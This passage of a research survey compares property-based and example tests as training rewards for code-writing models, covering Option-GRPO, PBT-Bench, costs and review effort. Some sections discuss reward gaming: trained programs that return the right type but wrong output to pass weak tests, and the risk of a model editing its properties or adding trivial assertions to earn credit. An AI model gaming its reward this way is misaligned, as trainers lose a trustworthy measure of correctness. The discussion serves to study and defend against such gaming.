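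The property in the paper's other case study would suit a reward much better. Players pass a ball *k* times according to a fixed rule, and the program must find the starting player that gives the largest sum of player numbers. Because *k* can be huge, the candidate program used a complicated shortcut. For *k* up to 100, the tester simulated the passes one by one and compared the sums. With three players and four passes, the simulation gave 4 for one starting player and the shortcut gave 5. A slow, simple program can therefore serve as the reference for a fast one on small inputs, but it cannot catch faults that appear only on large inputs.

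### A training reward with property tests at the top

Kadam (2026), in *Option-GRPO*, did use property-based tests as part of a training reward. The aim was to teach Qwen3-32B to use 12 Python libraries that it barely knew. When asked to name the function or class that did a given job, the model was right 10.5% of the time on average for these libraries, compared with 91.5% for NumPy. Kadam had no human-written tests or usage examples to train on, so the main part of the reward depended on how far a program got:

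| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Does not parse | 0.0 |
| Parses, but an import fails | 0.1 |
| Raises an error while running | 0.3 |
| Runs, but returns nothing | 0.5 |
| Returns a value of the expected type | 0.7 |
| Passes the property-based tests | 1.0 |

The full method adds smaller rewards for concise code and for agreeing with the other programs in the group. It also trains the model on single calls before whole programs, and lets it choose common sequences of calls ("options") as single steps.

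An algorithm, not a language model, wrote these properties. It reads a library function's type annotations and generates tests to check that the result has the right type and a plausible size, that repeated runs agree, and that edge cases such as empty inputs work. It also copies any assertions from the function's source code. This produced 7,484 tests for 1,871 functions. Taking properties from the source is reasonable here because the library is trusted and the candidate is a separate program that calls it.

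The properties are mostly sound, but they are weak. One printed example filters a table with the values 1, 2 and 3 to keep those above 1, then checks that at most three rows remain. The right answer has two rows, but a filter that kept everything or nothing would also pass. The check that repeated runs agree is the tautology described in the section on strength. The examples also call the library directly, so no candidate could fail them as printed. The training code presumably applies the same checks to each candidate's output.

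Like other partial credit, these intermediate rewards can give a positive advantage to a program that fails the property tests. Suppose that in a group of 16, four programs pass, four only return the right type and eight raise an error. Ignoring the smaller rewards, the mean is 0.575 and the standard deviation is 0.295. The programs that pass get an advantage of +1.44, and the ones that only return the right type still get +0.42. The partial credit is useful while the model is learning to call the library at all, but later it could reinforce wrong answers.

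### Did the training produce correct programs?

Kadam tested the trained models on 132 tasks from the libraries' official tutorials, which were not used in training, by comparing outputs with those of reference programs. "Plain GRPO" uses only the reward in the table above, without the options or the staged training.

| Tasks | Scored by | Before training | Plain GRPO | Option-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
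| Generated | Property tests | 28.5% | 52.7% | 61.4% |
| Generated | Reference output | – | 44.7% | 54.2% |
| Tutorial | Property tests | – | 50.8% | 57.3% |
| Tutorial | Reference output | 21.4% | 43.6% | 51.8% |

Training with plain GRPO raised the model's scores by 24.2 points on the property tests and 22.2 points on the tutorial tasks with reference outputs. Most of the improvement was therefore real rather than a result of learning to satisfy weak tests.

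The tests were less reliable for longer programs. Of the solutions that passed, 95.4% of single calls matched the reference output, but only 76.6% of full programs did. Some of the mismatches may be acceptable alternatives. Kadam also looked for reward gaming by counting programs that returned the right type but the wrong output. The share was 18.2% for plain GRPO and 8.1% for Option-GRPO. Kadam took both measurements after training, so they show that the full method did better but not whether either model had become more prone to this error.

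None of these results isolate the effect of the property tests. Both trained models had them in their reward, and Kadam never removed only that step. The closest comparison replaced the whole reward with a binary one, and the score fell from 61.4% to 34.2%. But this also removed the partial credit for code that ran and the rewards for concise code and agreement. If the binary reward was 1 for passing the property tests, those tests alone raised the model's score only 5.7 points above where it started.

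Partial credit seems to have mattered much more here than in Li and colleagues' experiments on ordinary programming problems, where it brought no clear benefit. A plausible reason is that models rarely write programs that run when they don't know the library, so a binary reward gives every program in most groups the same score. The type of partial credit also differed, since Kadam's measures whether a program runs at all, while Li and colleagues' counted the tests it passed.

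### The missing training run

No published training run appears to have rewarded a code-writing model with properties written by another language model. The closest studies each differ from that setup in one way.

Some papers use example tests written by models. In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model with 4 billion parameters wrote the unit tests that supplied the reward for training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The trained model's programs and unit tests improved about as much as they did with trusted tests. *Code-A1* (2026) also uses example tests, and trains a code model and a test model against each other. These results make it more plausible that model-written properties could work, since they show that a reward need not come from people. But they may not hold for properties, because a false property can do more damage than a wrong example.

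Other methods reward code for satisfying a formal specification that the trainer supplies. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) removes part of a verified program, leaves the specification in place, and has a model restore the missing part. The model works over many turns, running a verifier and revising its code. Nearly every early attempt fails, so a reward based only on the verdict would give a proof that is one step short the same score as code that does not compile. The reward therefore uses the verifier's detailed diagnostics.

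In that study, the list of things to prove is also fixed before the model starts. If the list came from the submitted program, the model could shorten it, or earn credit for proving a loop invariant that is simply `true`. A reward based on model-written properties needs the same protection, so the model being trained should not be able to edit the properties, and assertions it adds to its own code should earn nothing.

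A third group trains the model that writes the specifications, as Huang and colleagues did with SpecRL. In *Re:Form* (2025), Claude wrote the reference specifications. The trained model gets a reward if its specification compiles, if the verifier finds it consistent with the code, and if it is at least as strong as Claude's. A specification is at least as strong if its precondition admits at least as many inputs and its postcondition excludes at least as many outputs. Model-written specifications therefore help determine the reward, but the model learns to write specifications rather than programs.

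Zhang's comparison of weak and strong example tests would be easy to adapt to the missing case. Its runs used the same random seeds, settings and computing budget and differed only in the reward, so a further run could use model-written properties in place of the tests. Zhang also sampled programs from the untrained model and flagged those that passed the weak tests but failed the stronger ones. This audit takes little computing, and a version for properties should also count the correct programs that they reject.

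## Whether properties take less effort than example tests

Model-written example tests can already supply a training reward that works, but a trainer might still choose properties if they took less effort for the same reliability. Language models have made both kinds of test easy to write. Most of the remaining effort goes into deciding what a correct program must do and checking that the tests require exactly that. Nobody seems to have measured how long this takes.

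### Six kinds of work

The two kinds of test divide the work differently:

| Work | Example tests | Properties |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what the task requires | For each chosen input | For every valid input |
| Writing the check | One line per example | A rule, often with helper code |
| Writing the generator | None, but someone has to choose the inputs | One generator per kind of input |
| Computing expected outputs | Once per example | Usually none |
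| Reviewing | Every output, and the choice of inputs | The rule, the helper code and the generator |
| Correcting false alarms | A mistake affects one input | A mistake can affect many inputs |

Example tests also require the first kind of work. *Intent Formalization* (2026) points out that even the expected output for a single input is a small piece of specification. Anyone who writes `factorize(12) == [2, 2, 3]` has decided that repeated factors count and that order matters, but only has to apply those decisions to 12.

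For `factorize`, a reviewer of the property-based test has to check five things: the three parts of the property, the `is_prime` function and the generator. The number of examples needed for the same protection depends on which ones are chosen. Two examples, 12 and 18, are enough to reject all five faulty mutants in the section on strength, as well as the program that drops repeats and the program that returns [*N*]. Most of these fail on 12, and 18 exposes the other two, one that stops looking for factors too early and one that skips 3.

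But anyone who picks 12 and 18 for this purpose already knows what the faults look like. Another program that tries no divisor above 50 would pass both examples, because it fails only on numbers with at least two prime factors above 50, such as 53 × 59 = 3,127. There are 168 such numbers up to 10,000, so the property-based test would catch this program in 82% of runs of 100 uniform draws.

Randomly chosen examples need no such foresight, but they take far more work. A reviewer would need about 100 of them to have a 95% chance of catching the program that uses < instead of ≤. The reviewer would confirm each expected list by multiplying its elements and checking that they are prime and in the right order, and so would apply the complete property by hand about 100 times.

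Properties take less time than example tests if the task needs more than *R*/*e* examples, where *e* is the time it takes to obtain and confirm one expected output, and *R* is the time it takes to review the property and its generator and to correct any false alarms. If an example takes 30 seconds and the property-based test takes 10 minutes, the break-even point is 20 examples.

### Are checks easier to write than programs?

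One argument for properties is that a model can often check an answer it could not have produced. He, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Use Property-Based Testing to Bridge LLM Code Generation and Validation*, the first version of the PGS paper, measured this on LiveCodeBench with DeepSeek-Coder-V2:

| Difficulty | Correct programs | Accurate checks |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 62.4% | 82.4% |
| Medium | 17.5% | 62.8% |
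| Hard | 1.1% | 48.9% |

The gap on hard problems is large, but the two columns may not be comparable. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the hidden tests, whereas the paper does not define what makes a check accurate. It also acknowledges that some generated properties cover only part of the specification. If a check only had to accept correct answers, one that always returned `True` would count as accurate.

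In the paper's opening example, the check for prime factorisation is the weak rule "sorted, product *N*", which the figure labels as partial. Some of the gap could therefore come from checks that require less than the task does.

The table also compares checks with programs, not with example tests. A model that cannot write a program for a hard problem may still be able to work out the answer for one small input. The closest evidence comes from PBT-Bench, where wrong assertions caused 59% of the sampled misses with example tests and 21% with properties. Hand-picked inputs that did not trigger the bug caused another 32% of the sampled misses with example tests. These figures are shares of the misses, so they do not show how often either kind of test was wrong.

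### More faults per test

A property-based test written by a person usually catches far more bugs than an example test. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, Ravi and Coblenz (2025) ran the test suites of 40 projects on mutants and found that the average property-based test caught about 50 times as many as the average unit test. Of the mutants that property-based tests caught, 76% were caught within the first 20 inputs, so much of the benefit takes little computing.

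A property-based test takes longer to write than a unit test, and several unit tests may catch the same mutant, so a property isn't necessarily 50 times as good a use of someone's time. The most effective tests in the study were simple. Those that looked for exceptions, checked types or checked whether a collection contained an item were over 19 times as effective as other kinds, probably because many mutants crash or return something of the wrong type. Programs from a capable model fail in such obvious ways less often, so these checks would probably do worse as a reward.

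Canedo found a similar advantage per test in the air traffic control simulator, but adding properties to the existing suite brought almost no benefit. Property-based tests killed between 6 and 33 times as many mutants per test as the existing hand-written tests, depending on the module. But of 366 mutants across four modules, they killed only three that the hand-written tests had missed. A few properties could therefore have replaced much of the example suite.

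The only controlled comparison of people using the two methods is small. In 2010, Claessen, Hughes and colleagues, in *Ranking Programs using Black Box Testing*, randomly assigned 13 students to QuickCheck or to HUnit, a unit-testing tool for Haskell. Each student had 50 minutes for each of three programming tasks. For the task of storing sets of integers as intervals, the researchers ran every student's tests on all the submitted programs and counted how many programs each suite found a bug in:

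| Tool | Faulty programs found by each student's tests | Average |
|---|---|---|
| QuickCheck | 0, 0, 0, 0, 8, 10, 11 | 4.1 |
| HUnit | 0, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 5.2 |

The worst QuickCheck suite that found anything matched the best HUnit suite. But four of the seven QuickCheck students found nothing, three of them because they submitted no tests, so the HUnit group did better on average. The quality of the students' programs did not differ significantly between the groups on any task. With so few people, these results only weakly suggest that properties are harder to start and more powerful once written. A language model makes starting somewhat easier, since it will nearly always write something.

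### What developers find hard

*Property-Based Testing in Practice* (Goldstein, Cutler and colleagues, 2024) reports on 30 interviews at Jane Street, a financial firm whose developers use property-based testing heavily. In 16 of the interviews, developers said that writing specifications slowed them down. One developer thought the most common failure was not knowing which properties to test. Another described a server whose answers to queries had no general rule to check.

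Six participants also called writing generators tedious, and seven called it high-effort. The hardest part was producing inputs that met a precondition and were varied enough to be useful. But 19 used generators that a tool derived automatically from the data types, and two said everyone would save work if more developers shared generators for their own types. Someone training a model could similarly save effort, for example by reusing one carefully reviewed generator of valid graphs across hundreds of graph problems.

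Many participants valued properties in code review, and one dreaded having to read 10,000 lines of tests when a short property could replace them. Others found examples easier to understand. Jane Street's usual example tests record what a program prints, and the developer approves that output instead of working out the expected output in advance. This works only if the program already exists, and a tired reviewer might approve its mistakes.

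Developers mostly used properties where they were easy to find. The most common kind, which came up in 17 interviews, compared the program with a reference implementation. Round-trip properties came up in 11. Goldstein and colleagues found no general preference for property-based or example-based tests, even though most participants liked property-based testing and the interviewers were researchers in the field. These interviews cover tests that people wrote. A model can now write much of the test code, but it cannot determine what an ambiguous task was meant to require.

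### Properties against examples in PBT-Bench

Jing and colleagues also gave their models an open-ended prompt, which asked for a test that fails on the current library and would pass once someone fixed the fault. No model used Hypothesis under this prompt, so the results come from example tests. The table compares the average share of bugs found:

| Model | Example tests | Properties | Difference in points |
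|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.3% | 81.2% | +41.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 53.5% | 78.0% | +24.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 31.4% | 54.3% | +22.9 |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 37.8% | 58.1% | +20.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 83.4% | +6.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.2% | 62.8% | +6.6 |
| GLM 5.1 | 66.6% | 72.1% | +5.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.2% | 61.0% | −3.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50.1% | 42.1% | −8.0 |

The differences for Gemini, GLM and DeepSeek are within the margin of error. Sonnet's gain is also less certain than it looks, because its recall depends on how the prompts are worded. One rewording of the open-ended prompt lowered Sonnet's recall by 11.5 points, and one rewording of the property prompt lowered it by about 7.

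Opus 4.8 has the largest gain, although its example tests found at least one bug in 97% of the problems. It usually stopped after that, having written a median of two test functions, compared with eight for Sonnet. The open-ended prompt mentioned that there might be several faults, but the property prompt asked much more firmly for tests of everything in the documentation.

To separate these effects, Jing and colleagues tried a shorter prompt. It still required Hypothesis and asked for tests that covered the specification, but it left out the list of property types, the target of at least five tests and the step-by-step instructions. The results below cover the problems that each model attempted under all three prompts:

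| Model | Open-ended prompt | Short property prompt | Full property prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.3% | 80.8% | 81.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 53.5% | 71.3% | 78.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.0% | 79.3% | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.1% | 49.6% | 60.9% |

Nearly all of Opus's gain came with the short prompt. Qwen gained from both steps, and neither of Sonnet's changes was statistically significant. DeepSeek dropped under the short prompt partly because 22% of those runs produced no test file.

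The short prompt introduced Hypothesis and the request for full coverage together, so the experiment can't show which of them helped Opus, and the 41.9 points don't measure how much better properties are than examples. Jing and colleagues think the request for coverage is the more likely cause. A prompt that asked for example tests of the whole specification would settle the question, but they did not run one.

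### The price of generating tests

PBT-Bench's spending allows a rough comparison of cost per bug. In the figures below, cost is the total fees divided by the number of runs, and the number of bugs found is estimated as average recall times the benchmark's 365 bugs.

| Model and prompt | Fees per run | Bugs found | Fees per bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, open-ended | $103 | 280 | $0.37 |
| Sonnet 4.6, full property prompt | $210 | 304 | $0.69 |
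| Opus 4.8, open-ended | $57 | 143 | $0.40 |
| Opus 4.8, short property prompt | $131 | 296 | $0.44 |
| Opus 4.8, full property prompt | $155 | 296 | $0.52 |

For both models, example tests cost less per bug found but found fewer bugs. With the full property prompt, each additional bug cost about 64 cents for Opus and $4.40 for Sonnet. For Sonnet, a second run with example tests would have cost about the same as switching to properties.

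Finding bugs in real software costs more because most of the code is correct. In 2025, Maaz and colleagues spent $5,474 testing 933 Python modules, which came to $5.56 per bug report. They judged 56% of a sample of the reports valid, so each valid bug cost about $9.93. The uncertainty in that 56% alone means the cost could be anywhere from about $8 to $13. Only 32% of the reports were both valid and worth sending to the maintainers, and each of those cost about $17.

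In 2026, Naziri and colleagues paid about $2.2 per tested feature with Claude Opus 5, whether they used the agent or Proptest-AI. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the agent cost about 4 cents per feature. The databases, compilers and system tools also needed a harness, the code that starts the program and passes it inputs. Each of the three harnesses served two programs and took about 30 minutes to write with a model's help.

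### The cost that nobody counted

None of these prices includes the time people spent reading tests and judging failures. Maaz et al. and Naziri et al. both had people check failures by hand, but neither group reported how many hours it took.

Review could easily cost more than generation. If one person spends 15 minutes on each report from the 2025 agent, at $60 an hour, review adds $15 to the $5.56 cost of generating the report. Each valid bug then costs about $37 instead of $9.93. At that rate, checking all 984 reports would take 246 hours.

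Two methods with similar fees can also require very different amounts of review. The agent and Proptest-AI cost nearly the same with Opus 5, and Naziri and colleagues estimate that they exposed similar numbers of real failures, about 190 and 170 respectively. But 30% of the agent's sampled failures were real, compared with 13% of Proptest-AI's, so a reviewer would read three or four failures from the agent to find a real one, and seven or eight from Proptest-AI.

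A bug hunter can ignore tests that pass, but using tests for training requires someone to read those too, because their properties may be weak. That can mean reading a lot of code. The three harnesses contained 511 lines, or 1.8% of the test code that the agent wrote with Opus 5 for those six programs, which implies a total of roughly 28,000 lines for 1,208 tests.

A quick reading may also give little protection. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) reports a controlled experiment in which 86 participants judged whether postconditions accurately described a function's behaviour. The researchers varied whether the postcondition was correct and whether it came with an accurate comment, a poor one or none. The participants judged poorly and were overconfident. They could see the function and knew to assume it was correct, whereas a reviewer of a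 new training task may have only the problem statement. The experiment did not test how well people judge example tests, which might be just as hard.

Reviewing a property is easier with examples of what it accepts. For 12, the rule "sorted, product *N*" accepts [2, 2, 3], but also [2, 6], [3, 4] and [12]. Most people would notice that the rule allows non-prime factors faster from that list than from the code. Some of the Jane Street developers already worked this way, with eight inspecting generated inputs and seven deliberately adding bugs to see whether their tests caught them.

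### Turning examples into properties

A tool can sometimes generalise a project's existing example tests. *Teralizer* (2025) does this for Java without a language model, and nobody has to write a property or a generator. Like Bauer and colleagues' tool, it uses symbolic execution to derive a generator and a formula for the result, but only for the path that an example test follows.

The benefit depends on how good the example tests already are. *Teralizer* raised the mutation scores of automatically generated suites by 0.8 to 3.9 percentage points, but it raised the scores of mature suites written by developers by only 0.05 to 0.07 points. Bauer and colleagues found that on 11 ordinary Java projects, Teralizer killed just 35 more mutants per run than EvoSuite's example tests, a gain of 0.2 points. The tool handles only methods that have no side effects and take simple values as inputs, and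 its support for strings is limited.

As with other properties derived from code, the program has to be trustworthy. A language model could instead generalise from examples and a problem statement, but two examples fit many rules. For instance, 12 → [2, 2, 3] and 18 → [2, 3, 3] both fit the false rule that every number has exactly three prime factors.

### Which tests cost less for which task

A reward needs tests for every training task, so small amounts of money and time per task add up. For 10,000 tasks, the agent's fees would be about $22,000 at the Opus 5 price and $430 at the GLM price. With either model, a person who spent five minutes reviewing each task would need 833 hours. A trainer will probably have to review a sample instead, and 300 tasks would take 25 hours. The choice between properties and examples then depends mostly on how many mistakes the unreviewed tests contain, and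 the better choice differs by task.

Example tests take less effort than properties when the task has a trusted reference solution and one right answer per input, because the reference can produce hundreds of expected outputs with no extra work. Examples are also better for tasks with only a few distinct cases, such as naming the day of the week for a number from 1 to 7, where seven examples cover every case. They are better for arbitrary business rules that no general law describes too, although someone has to list the cases.

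Properties take less effort than example tests when many answers are correct. If a program has to colour a map so that neighbouring regions differ, an example test with one expected colouring would fail most correct programs, while a property can check any colouring in a few lines. But if the task asks for as few colours as possible, that property is too weak, because it accepts a new colour for every region. He et al. use a very similar example to argue for properties. Checking that a colouring is valid is easy, but checking that no valid colouring uses fewer colours can be as hard as solving the problem. On small maps, a slow program can do this check by trying every possibility.

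Properties also take less effort than example tests when a task has one right answer but many ways to go wrong, provided that the complete rule is short. Examples include `factorize`, sorting, and most tasks with an exact inverse, such as lossless compression. If the model can find only a partial rule, the property saves less effort than it appears to, because someone still has to notice what the rule leaves out.

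For most other tasks, a few trusted examples and a few properties are likely to take less effort than a large set of either. Adding the examples 12 and 18 to the `factorize` property takes a reviewer perhaps a minute and helps to catch false rules before training. PBT-Bench offers some support for mixing the two. Sonnet's properties found 86.8% of the bugs in at least two of three runs, and adding the bugs that its example tests found just as consistently raised the share to 95.1%. Some of that gain may come from making more attempts, which Jing and colleagues did not rule out by comparing it with the gain from three more runs of properties.
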